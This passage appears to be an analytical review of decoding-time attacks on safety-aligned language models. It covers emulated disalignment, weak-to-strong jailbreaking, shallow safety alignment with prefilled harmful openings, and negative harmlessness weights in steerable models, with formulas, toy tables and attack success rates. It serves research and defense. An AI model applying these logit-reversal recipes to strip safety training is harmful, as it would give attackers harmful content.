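| α = 2 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

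A short formula explains the turn. Let s be the log of the ratio of a token's base probability to its aligned probability. As α grows, the log of that token's probability changes at the rate

s(token) − average of s over the tokens the combination currently produces

A token gains probability while its s is above the average and loses probability once the average passes it. Here s is about 2.3 for compliance and 9.2 for junk. The average starts at 1.4, so compliance rises at first. As junk becomes more common, the average rises too. It passes 2.3 shortly after α = 0.5, and compliance falls from then on. The same rule applies to whole responses in the exact version of the method. The reversal therefore favors whatever alignment made rarest relative to the base model, which includes more than harmful answers.

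Zhou and colleagues compare the decline to reward over-optimization in ordinary training, where a model keeps earning more of an imperfect reward while its real performance gets worse. Here the imperfect reward is how strongly the aligned model disfavors a response, which stands in for harmfulness. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and proves, under stated conditions, that the slope of the true reward crosses zero only once as optimization intensifies. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect reward can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery, depending on how its errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors.

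Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes the same problem in auditing. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, amplifies the change made by training instead of reversing it, which corresponds to a λ above 1. Its researchers had to balance amplification against the coherence of the output, and they recommend a smaller coefficient when the two models' logits are further apart.

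The value of α therefore has no fixed meaning across model pairs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared six fine-tuned versions of one model. Their rates of a particular coding error were quite different when plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model, over a range in which the error rate changed about ten-thousandfold.

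The Alpaca pair tolerated a stronger reversal than the other three before its output broke down. Zhou and colleagues attribute this resilience to Alpaca's earlier training in following instructions. Another likely reason is that Alpaca and Beaver both answer in dialogue form, so the difference between them consists largely of safety training. Llama 2 and its chat version also differ in format, style and willingness to answer at all, and reversal amplifies those differences along with the harmful ones.

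### Whether safer models become more harmful

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety alignment may backfire, because more effort spent on making a model safe creates more potential for harm if someone reverses it. West and Aydin (2024) make a similar argument about alignment in general in *The AI Alignment Paradox*. They reason that training a model to behave well teaches it to separate good from bad. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else it knows, an adversary can flip it without disturbing the model's other abilities.

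Their main example is an adversary who adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They also imagine an attack that needs no access to the model's internals, in which a second model edits finished answers to reflect opposite values. A better-aligned model would be better at turning bad text into good text, so it would supply cleaner training examples for an editor that does the reverse. The article is an opinion piece without experiments, and they claim only that better alignment "may" make misalignment easier.

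Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected answers in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, then aligned it at seven strengths by varying 1/β from 1/8 to 8. They also trained seven models directly to prefer the rejected answers. They then applied emulated disalignment to each aligned model at several values of α. A separate reward model, trained on the same dataset, scored the safety of every model's responses to harmful queries.

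Over the lower part of the range, safer aligned models became more harmful when reversed, as predicted, and an α above 1 strengthened the effect. Emulated disalignment also produced more harmful responses than direct training at the matching strength. This was unexpected because the method only approximates such training, though direct training is an approximation too.

The pattern failed with the most strongly aligned models, where emulated disalignment was far less harmful than direct training and raising α widened the gap. At 1/β = 8, it tended to produce very brief responses, with little room for harmful content. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a reversal this strong requires planning across the whole response, which a token-level rule cannot provide. They found that a smaller α still worked on these models.

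The algebra suggests a simpler reading. Substituting the formula for the aligned model into the formula for its reversal gives

p_disaligned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · exp(−(α/β) · r(x, y))

The result depends only on the ratio of α to β. Using α = 1 to reverse a model trained at 1/β = 8 is the same as using α = 8 to reverse one trained at 1/β = 1. The most strongly aligned models probably failed for the same reason that a large α fails, so a smaller α should help, and it did.

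The same equation weakens the backfire argument. If two aligned models differ only in β, an attacker can obtain the same reversed models from either one by adjusting α. Stronger alignment then increases the effect of a given α, but adds no potential for harm that an attacker couldn't get from the weaker model with a larger α. The experiment compared reversed models at the same α, so it reversed the more strongly aligned model further. The equivalence is exact only for whole responses and perfectly optimized models, so real pairs may depart from it.

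One version of the argument still holds. Better alignment may also mean a more accurate reward, from better data or wider coverage of harmful requests. This would give an attacker a more reliable guide to harmful responses, since no choice of α can make up for a reward that misses a category of harm. West and Aydin make a similar point about a clean distinction between good and bad. The synthetic experiment does not test this version of the argument, because all seven aligned models learned from the same data.

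Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could also pair each base model with each of the three aligned models, using one α throughout. Llama 1 became slightly more harmful when they subtracted Llama 2's chat model (33.5 percent) than when they subtracted its own counterpart, Vicuna (32.0 percent). This small difference fits the idea that the more carefully aligned model gives better guidance. But Alpaca became most harmful when they subtracted its own counterpart (47.0 percent, against 46.2 percent with Llama 2's chat model).

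*From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) reran emulated disalignment on three other chat models. The method raised the average harmful rate from 2.2 to 48.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 4.7 to 31.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 26.8 to 28.7 percent for Mistral 7B. The safest model became the most harmful, as the backfire argument predicts. But the three also have different base models, whose own harmfulness the study did not measure. Zhou and colleagues' main experiment does not show the same pattern. The aligned model added 9 points over the control for Llama 2, the safest of the four models, and 10 points for Mistral, the least safe.

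Even where alignment adds to the potential for harm, aligning a model less would be a poor remedy. Without an aligned counterpart, the maliciously instructed Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses 21 percent of the time and the control 28 percent. Withdrawing the chat model would deny attackers the remaining 9 points but leave ordinary users with a model without safety training. The argument is more relevant to whether to publish the base model alongside the aligned one.

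### What the method requires

Emulated disalignment needs both models' full token probabilities at every step. A commercial service's short list of likely tokens may omit the tokens that reversal promotes, because the aligned model assigns them low probability.

The two models must also share a vocabulary, as models from the same family usually do. The method in *ALIGNBEAM* can add safety without a shared vocabulary, but Zhou and colleagues expected their basic method to fail on mismatched vocabularies and left extensions to later work. Reversal is probably more sensitive to poorly matched tokens, because subtraction can turn a small error in an unlikely token's probability into a large error in the result.

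The third requirement is a base model without safety training. It need not be the model that the aligned one was trained from, as the mixed Llama and Alpaca pairs show. All nine combinations were more harmful than their base models alone, although Beaver gave much weaker results than the other aligned models with two of the three base models. A developer who withholds a base model therefore removes the best option for reversal, but another base model with the same vocabulary may partly replace it.

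Reversal is also limited by what the base model knows. The formula multiplies probabilities the base model already assigns, so it can make a rare response common but cannot supply facts the model never learned, as fine-tuning on new material can.

### Results on newer models

No known replication of the harmfulness experiment uses a model released in 2025 or 2026. Chae and colleagues reran it on older models and described the output as often truncated or ungrammatical, which suggests that coherence remained a problem. It is unclear whether the method works as well on recent models, which have longer and more varied training after the base stage. If the two published models differ in many ways besides safety, reversal has more non-harmful behavior to amplify.

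In the closest recent work, Reichherzer and colleagues applied the same formula to Qwen3-8B, a model released in 2025. They again measured α from the base model, but studied insecure code instead of harmful conversation. They wanted to measure failures that safety training had made too rare to count. In the main example, the model had to write a comparison of two secret tokens that takes the same time whatever their contents. It failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

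Two thousand samples from either the base model or the securely fine-tuned one typically contained no failures. When the researchers reversed the fine-tuning well past the base model, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. They used the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and extended the line back to the original models. Of the 41 failure rates estimated this way, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting.

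The failure rate rose from less than about 1 in 2,000 to 12 in 100, a much larger amplification than Zhou and colleagues saw. But the setting was also much easier. The response was a single short expression and the fine-tuning had targeted little else, so the two models differed almost entirely in the failure being measured. The result confirms that the arithmetic works on a 2025 model when the two versions differ mainly in one behavior, but it does not establish how a reversed general-purpose chat model would respond to harmful requests.

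The method had more trouble with longer answers. When models wrote complete functions for a secure programming benchmark, some failures that occurred naturally in the original models almost never appeared after amplification. A reversed model can therefore fail often without showing every kind of failure the original is prone to, so an auditor who relies on it may miss some of them.

Reichherzer and colleagues argue in their ethics statement that the method gives an attacker little, because anyone able to run it already has the less safe of the two models. They are right about access, but in their own example the less safe model almost never failed until they contrasted it with the safer one. An attacker can therefore have a model without being able to get a given behavior out of it.

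Goodfire used amplification in the forward direction to detect harm that training had introduced. It fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and then asked the model an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplifying the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning raised the rate to 1 in 30. The company recommends the technique for finding unwanted behavior but warns that it would overstate how often that behavior occurs in normal use.

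The contrast can also strengthen safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* tested an intervention that penalizes tokens the base model favors more than the aligned model does. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of attacks that write the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. Most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by no more than one or two points. A user who controls the software can leave out the penalty or reverse its sign.

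## Steering a large model with two small ones: weak-to-strong jailbreaking

Emulated disalignment combines a base model and an aligned model of similar size, so reversing a 70-billion-parameter chat model would normally mean running two models that large. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) use less compute to get harmful answers from such a model. They leave its weights unchanged and shift its output by the difference between the outputs of two small models, one unsafe and one safe. They first released the work in 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

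At each step, the software multiplies the large model's probability for every token by a ratio taken from the small pair:

p_steered(token) ∝ p_large safe(token) · [ p_small unsafe(token) / p_small safe(token) ]^γ

The method subtracts the small safe model's logits from the small unsafe model's, multiplies the difference by an amplification factor γ, and adds the result to the large model's logits. Proxy-tuning uses the same arithmetic to add alignment to a large base model, while here the small pair removes it. The basic method needs all three models to share a vocabulary.

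The small unsafe model can be an ordinary base model or a chat model that the attacker has fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The three-token example shows how much this choice matters. Below, the small aligned and base models keep their earlier probabilities, the other two models are new, and γ is 1.

| | Refuse | Comply | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aligned model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
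| Small aligned model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small base model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Large model steered with the base model | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Large model steered with the fine-tuned model | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The large model's odds of refusing rather than complying start at 98 to 1. The small base model's odds of refusing are 1/45 of its aligned version's, so steering with it lowers the large model's odds to about 2.2 to 1, and refusal is still more likely. The fine-tuned small model's odds are 1/810 of the aligned version's, so steering with it lowers the large model's odds to 0.12 to 1, and compliance becomes more likely. Steering with the base model approximates the large model before alignment, while steering with the fine-tuned one approximates the large model after the same harmful fine-tuning.

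### Why the small models matter mostly at the start

An attacker would gain little if the small models determined the whole answer, because a 7-billion-parameter model contains less knowledge than a 70-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the small models' influence fades as the answer grows, because the safe and unsafe small models assign increasingly similar probabilities to the next token. The ratio of those probabilities approaches 1, which leaves the large model's own probabilities nearly unchanged.

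The researchers checked this on three versions of Llama 2: the 7-billion-parameter chat model, a copy of it fine-tuned to answer harmful questions (the unsafe model), and the 13-billion-parameter chat model. All three received the same question and the same partial answer, which the unsafe model extended for up to 256 steps. Averaged over 500 samples, the KL divergence between the safe and unsafe models was highest at the first tokens and then fell. The models' ten most likely tokens overlapped by about 50 percent at first and by more than 60 percent later.

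The token overlap is weaker evidence than the falling divergence. Four of the top ten tokens can still differ late in an answer, although the lower-ranked ones often have little probability. The 13-billion-parameter chat model also diverged more from the unsafe model than the smaller chat model did, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as stronger resistance to harmful input. Some of that gap is probably due to size alone, since the unsafe model was a modified copy of the smaller chat model.

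The fading is an average trend across many answers, and the software recalculates the ratio at every token. If the safe small model would refuse halfway through an answer and the unsafe one would not, the ratio moves away from 1 again and pushes the large model toward continuing. An attack that only supplies the opening words can't counter a later refusal in this way.

### Shallow safety alignment

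The measurements fit a wider finding that safety training can change a model's output mainly over the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Their first piece of evidence is that refusals are very uniform. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The researchers then had base models continue from a few words of refusal. This reduced the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. The rate for Google's Gemma base model fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. A model that has only learned how to start a refusal can therefore look almost as safe as one with full safety training.

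Next, they fed harmful answers to aligned and base models and compared the two models' predictions at each position. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, for both Llama and Gemma. The Llama 3.1 8B study mentioned earlier found the same decline. Finally, they tested how an aligned model continues an answer that already starts with harmful tokens. The Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time after five such tokens and 57.0 percent of the time after forty.

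As an extreme example, training can bring the probability of a harmful response almost to zero by suppressing only its first token, leaving everything after it as it was in the base model. The response then stays unlikely only as long as nobody interferes with the first token.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start a refusal halfway through a harmful reply. In the later phase, the model earns rewards on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

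*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training updates work. For a token with probability p under the model, the standard training loss pushes the token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p. Given the start of a refusal, a base model already assigns high probability to the rest, so training mostly changes the opening. The paper's theorem assumes that the base model's probability for each later token is close to 1. In measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, that probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. This supports the claim that the learning signal weakens at later tokens, but not that it disappears.

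Shallowness also makes the small unsafe model easy to produce. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after six training steps. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

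### Results on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues mainly attacked the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 instructions) and MaliciousInstruct (100 questions). To make the small unsafe model, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs that did not overlap with either test set. They averaged the results of each experiment over three random seeds. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The harm score was the output of a reward model trained on human preferences, with the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more harmful responses.

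Results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| | AdvBench success | AdvBench harm score | MaliciousInstruct success | MaliciousInstruct harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.2% | 0.77 | 0% | 0.77 |
| Small unsafe model alone | 96.5% | 3.36 | 99.0% | 3.14 |
| Large model steered with fine-tuned small model | 99.2% | 3.90 | 100% | 4.30 |
| Large model steered with small base model | 35.7% | 3.11 | 35.0% | 3.35 |
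| Large model at its most harmful temperature | 80.3% | 1.84 | 99.0% | 2.56 |

The last row shows an older attack that needs no second model. It samples answers at 20 temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens, and keeps the most harmful answer.

The success rates near 100 percent depend on fine-tuning. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the large model, but still has to collect harmful examples and train the small one on them. Only one version uses every model as its developer published it. It replaces the fine-tuned small model with a base model, and it succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this rate high, and it is far above the large model's own 0.2 percent, but the attack still fails on nearly two-thirds of requests.

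Fine-tuning the small model takes much less computation than fine-tuning the large one, and one small model can steer several larger ones. The same unsafe 7-billion-parameter model steered both Llama 2 targets. Running the pair of small models alongside the 70-billion-parameter model adds about 20 percent to the computation. At 16 bits per parameter, the three models take up about 168 gigabytes, compared with 280 for two 70-billion-parameter models.

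In a further test, a pruned model with 1.3 billion parameters replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, and the attack had a 74.0 percent success rate on AdvBench. The paper gives the pruned model's size as 3.7 percent of the target's, but that figure matches the safe and unsafe small models combined, and each is less than 2 percent. Shrinking the pair saves little compute, since the attacker still has to run the 70-billion-parameter target.

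### Why success rates and harm scores disagree

The temperature attack has a much higher success rate than steering with a base model, but a lower harm score. The success rate is based on a phrase list that only detects refusals, while the harm score depends on the content of the response. High temperatures probably produce many answers that neither refuse nor help.

GPT-4 also rated a sample of the responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The temperature attack averaged only 1.75 on AdvBench, despite its 80.3 percent success rate. Steering with the base model averaged 3.36. That average is too high to include all the responses if the failures were true refusals, because even with a 5 for every success and a 1 for every failure, it would be only about 2.4. Either the researchers left the failures out of the average, or the phrase list classified many harmful answers as refusals.

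The fake credit card example, in which a blended model voiced disapproval and then answered, shows how a successful attempt could be counted as a failure. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, chose a language model as judge partly to avoid this problem. If such attempts were miscounted here, the 35 percent figure understates how often steering with a base model works. If 3.36 was calculated without the failed attempts, it describes only the minority that succeeded.

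Zhao and colleagues also report GPT-4 averages as low as 0.31 for some of the other attacks, which is below the minimum of the scale they describe. Small differences in these scores therefore deserve little weight.

To check the automated measures, paid raters assessed 100 responses from the steered 13-billion-parameter model. They agreed with the phrase list every time on whether the attack had succeeded, but the attack's success rate on that set of questions was 99 percent, so the check included almost no failures to test that agreement. The raters' harm ratings correlated moderately with the harm score (0.43) and with GPT-4's ratings (0.47).

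### What the large model contributes

The small unsafe model already complied with 96.5 percent of the AdvBench requests. An attacker with this model doesn't need the large one to get an answer, so steering is worth the trouble only if the large model's answers are better.

Zhao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the large model contributes to the answers. The first is that the steered models' wording differs from the small unsafe model's. They compared the answers using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.21, below the 0.3 that they treat as a sign of reasonable similarity. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.79 to 0.87, so the answers were similar in content but not copies. Two answers sampled from the same model could also have a low BLEU score, and without a comparison between such answers it is hard to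 know how much of the difference comes from the large model.

The other evidence is the rise in harmfulness. On AdvBench, the harm score rose from 3.36 for the small unsafe model to 3.90 for the steered 70-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4's rating rose from 3.47 to 4.07. The steered 13-billion-parameter model also outscored one of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned directly, by 3.85 to 3.73 on AdvBench and 4.29 to 3.47 on MaliciousInstruct.

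Part of this increase may come from γ. If the large model were identical to the small safe one, the two would cancel at γ = 1 and leave the small unsafe model. A higher γ would then make the result more extreme than the unsafe model, even without a large model. The main comparisons used a γ above 1, and harm scores rose with γ for both target sizes. Size seems to have added little, since the steered 13- and 70-billion-parameter models had almost the same harm scores on both sets of requests.

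The other model families give mixed support:

| AdvBench | Success before steering | Success after | Harm score, small unsafe model | Harm score, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 99.2% | 3.36 | 3.90 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 67.7% | 99.2% | 4.69 | 4.82 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1% | 100% | 4.89 | 4.99 |

For Baichuan2 and InternLM, two Chinese open-weight families, the steered models scored only about 0.1 higher than their small unsafe models. The gain was larger in GPT-4's ratings, at about 0.7 for each. Before any attack, both targets already complied with most requests, and Vicuna complied with 85.0 percent. The paper's claim of at least 99 percent success on five models is accurate, but only the two Llama 2 models refused reliably enough beforehand to show how well the attack overcomes refusals.

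Later researchers used mathematics problems to test whether steering preserves the large model's ability. These are a better test because their answers can be checked, while the harm score and GPT-4's rating do not establish whether an answer is correct.

### Newer targets and a theory of the formula

Zhao and colleagues ran one test on a newer model family, steering Llama 3 70B with an unsafe Llama 3 8B. The success rate on MaliciousInstruct was above 95 percent.

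Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, tested the approach on Llama 3.3 70B and on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained more heavily for safety. They also changed the formula, because multiplying by a ratio is unstable when both probabilities are tiny, the same junk-token problem that limits emulated disalignment. Their version restrains increases for unlikely tokens. It had higher success rates than earlier methods, most clearly on gpt-oss-120b, and lost almost no accuracy on mathematics problems. The mathematics result is better evidence than the similarity scores that a steered model keeps the large model's abilities, although it doesn't test those abilities on harmful requests.

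In the same paper, Lu and colleagues explain why such simple arithmetic works. They treat safety training as a distortion of the large model's predictions and ask how best to recover the original ones. They assume that the small unsafe model's probabilities are right on average about the text an unaligned model would produce, and that the small safe model predicts, on average, what the large aligned model will do. Under these assumptions, the formula with γ = 1 gives the largest guaranteed improvement in cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. The expected improvement is at least the KL divergence between the small unsafe and small safe models, so the guarantee is strongest at the first tokens of a refusal, where the two models disagree most.

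Lu and colleagues call the assumptions idealized and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as real models depart from them. The theory also covers only a return to the model's behavior before alignment. The attack can go further than that if the small model is fine-tuned on harmful answers or if γ is above 1.

All these experiments used open-weight models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to closed services that reveal some token probabilities, but describe this as unverified. Providers have since restricted access to those probabilities. An attacker would also need a way to make the service continue from a token it had not generated.

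### Gradient ascent and deeper alignment

Zhao and colleagues tried a defense called gradient ascent, which runs fine-tuning backwards to make a model less likely to give the example answers. They ran 100 steps on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 200 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Accuracy on school mathematics problems barely changed, falling from 32.2 to 31.5 percent in one setup and from 35.0 to 34.9 percent in another.

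The introduction to *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* reports that the defense reduces attack success by 20 percent. In the detailed results, it lowers success by 20 to 40 percentage points against attacks that vary sampling settings such as temperature, but by only 5 to 10 points against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. That attack succeeds about 99 percent of the time without the defense, so it still works roughly nine times in ten with it. The conference's lay summary of the paper calls the defense partial.

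The formula suggests that gradient ascent did so little because it changes the large model but not the small pair. If it made the large model in the three-token example ten times more resistant, the odds of refusal would rise from 98 to 980. Steering with the fine-tuned model would still divide those odds by 810, leaving refusal and compliance almost equally likely, and a γ of 1.03 would make them equal.

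Deeper alignment addresses shallowness more directly. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. The trained model diverged more from the base model at later tokens. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The model did only slightly worse on ordinary instructions. But Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way refused only about 40 percent of the time after 500 harmful tokens, so the training had mostly moved the point of failure further into the answer.

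Later training methods also spread the change over more of the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding how to answer. Its safety training changes the model's output throughout the assessment, but the effect fades after the decision.

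None of these three methods has a published test against weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Rachidy and colleagues argue that deeper refusals don't solve the underlying problem, since an attacker who changes the logits at every step can suppress a late refusal the same way as an early one. They instead train models to respond with harmless information on a related topic, which gives the attacker no refusal to suppress. Their tests used a forced opening and penalties on refusal words, not a pair of small models.

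The effect of deeper alignment on weak-to-strong jailbreaking probably depends on which models receive it. If a developer deepens the alignment of only the large model, the small safe and unsafe models will differ little at the later tokens where the large model now refuses, so the attack will have little to counter those refusals with. If the small safe model gets the same training, it will differ from an unsafe version at those later tokens too, and the attack can counter refusals further into the answer. The small models would then influence more of the text, which might make the answer less capable but would not necessarily make it safe.

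## Zero and negative harmlessness weights in steerable models

The methods described so far weaken alignment against the developer's intentions, but some developers deliberately build an adjustable control into a model. A steerable model has a weight for each of several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a user can change the balance after training. When the harmlessness weight, w, is zero, harmlessness doesn't count, and when w is negative, harm counts in a response's favor. Whether a user can set w to zero or below depends on how the model uses the weight and on who runs the software.

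### One model for each objective

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding. The developer tunes a separate copy of one reference model for each objective, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference. To generate each token, the software multiplies each copy's logits by a weight the user has chosen, adds the results and outputs the token with the highest total.

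The rule follows from the earlier formula for an optimally aligned model. If p_ref is the reference model and p₁ and p₂ are the copies tuned for two rewards, the best model for a weighted sum of those rewards is

p(y | x) ∝ p_ref · (p₁/p_ref)^w₁ · (p₂/p_ref)^w₂ = p_ref^(1−w₁−w₂) · p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂

If the weights sum to 1, the reference model's exponent is zero, so the software doesn't need to run that model. With a weight of 1−w on helpfulness and w on harmlessness, the result is the λ formula with the helpfulness-tuned model in place of the base model. As before, the formula is exact for whole responses and approximate for single tokens.

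The method was meant for ordinary customization. In one test, Shi and colleagues gave 75 percent of the weight to a coding model, 10 percent to a model tuned for safety and 15 percent to a general assistant. The blend scored 45.1 percent on a coding benchmark and had a toxicity rate of 0.6 percent on another benchmark, compared with 41.7 percent and 5 percent for the coding model alone. These weights are all positive, as the paper's problem statement assumes, but the software can compute the sum just as easily with negative weights.

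### The safety experiment

Shi and colleagues tried negative weights on Alpaca, which has had no safety training. They tuned one copy on pairs of answers labeled for which was better, and another on pairs labeled for which was safer. They then ran the blend on 200 prompts and used two published reward models to score the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lower harmlessness scores mean more predicted harm.

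| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (3, −2) | (4, −3) | (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

The harmlessness score fell at every step, and the first step below zero accounted for more than half of the total drop. Helpfulness rose by 1.4 points and then returned to roughly its starting point. The responses therefore became more harmful without becoming less helpful, at least as measured by the reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and doesn't check whether the information is correct.

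Because the weights must sum to 1, each reduction in the harmlessness weight also raised the helpfulness weight, so the table can't separate the effect of rewarding harm from the effect of weighting helpfulness at 2 to 5. A cleaner test would keep the helpfulness weight at 1, set the harmlessness weight to −1 and restore the reference model with an exponent of 1. The scores have no natural unit, so they can't be converted into a share of harmful responses or compared with the attack success rates of other studies.

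The text was more coherent than the emulated disalignment results might suggest. A harmlessness weight of −4 is arithmetically the same as an α of 4, and the sample response at that setting was mostly readable, though it contained invented words. One likely reason is that the two models were tuned from the same Alpaca model and differed in little besides their learned preferences, so the subtraction magnified few unrelated differences.

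### Whether a harmless model has learned the opposite

Shi and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to tune an unsafe model, because a model tuned for a reward has also learned the reverse of that reward. The attacker only has to change the sign of a weight, whereas the most effective version of weak-to-strong jailbreaking needed harmful training examples. The implied reward supports this conclusion, since it ranks responses from best to worst and changing its sign reverses the ranking.

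A reversed model still isn't identical to one trained for harm. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a harmless model and a harmful one from the same starting point. For the harmful model, they swapped the labels in the harmlessness data so that training favored the worse answer of each pair. They then compared the changes in the two models' parameters using cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Across three base models, the similarity was between −0.47 and −0.68. The two kinds of training moved the parameters in broadly opposite directions, but much of the change was specific to each.

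Liang and colleagues found that the difference was useful. They could make a model more harmless by adding only the changes from "good" training, or by also subtracting the changes from "bad" training. Doing both raised the harmlessness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.27 to 3.25. Some of that gain may come from the size of the combined change, which is about 1.8 times as large as either change alone if the two are equally large. Even so, the low similarity suggests that reversing a harmless model produces an approximation of a harmful one. Parameters are an indirect guide, because models with quite different parameters can behave alike.

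### What zero leaves and what a negative weight adds

Zero and negative weights specify different behavior. Suppose β is 1 and a reference model is equally likely to give three responses to a risky question: a refusal, a careful answer that leaves out the dangerous part, or a reckless answer that is equally helpful.

| | Refusal | Careful answer | Reckless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 0 | 2 | 2 |
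| Harmlessness reward | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Probability at weights (0.5, 0.5) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Probability at weights (1, 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Probability at weights (2, −1) | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |

At a harmlessness weight of zero, the model rarely refuses, and an answer's harmfulness doesn't affect how likely the model is to give it. At −1, harmfulness makes an answer more likely. A zero weight is most dangerous for requests where the helpful answer is itself harmful. A negative weight can also make answers to harmless questions more harmful, as emulated disalignment did, because almost any question has some answers that are more harmful than others.

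The effect of a zero harmlessness weight depends on which objectives are left. Shi and colleagues tuned three copies of a Llama 2 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and scored them on 2,000 prompts. The harmlessness-tuned copy scored 1.62 on harmlessness. Neither of the other two was trained on harmlessness, but the humor-tuned copy scored 0.45 and the helpfulness-tuned copy −1.15. Rewarding helpfulness evidently pushed the model toward harm, probably because some of the prompts asked for help with something harmful.

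The effect of a zero harmlessness weight also depends on the model that training started from. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) built a steerable version of Qwen3.5-9B, a recent Alibaba model, and asked it about manipulation techniques in marketing. The model declined and offered ethical strategies when all the weight was on harmlessness. When harmlessness had zero weight, it described a pricing trick but still included a caveat about ethics.

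The model's mean harmlessness score also never fell below about 6.6 in any setting, including a zero weight. The Llama 3.1 8B model of Liang and colleagues reached only 3.25 with harmlessness fully switched on, using the same scoring model and prompts from the same dataset. A zero weight removes only what the harmlessness objective added during steerable training, so any caution the starting model already had remains.

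### Why merging parameters breaks down

Combining models by averaging their parameters takes less compute, because only one model has to run. Shi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca with the same weights. At (2, −1) the merged model still wrote a readable answer, but at harmlessness weights of −2 and below it repeated a single word.

Blending logits and merging parameters give the same result only if the models differ only in their final linear layer. The rest of the network multiplies parameters together and applies nonlinear functions. Attention, for example, multiplies query parameters by key parameters, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But averaging a reversed model with an ordinary one makes the parameters partly cancel. When Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two small models, merging the models worked noticeably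 worse, while blending their logits was unaffected. They also proved that merging may be unable to produce the best model for a mixture of rewards, even when every weight is positive.

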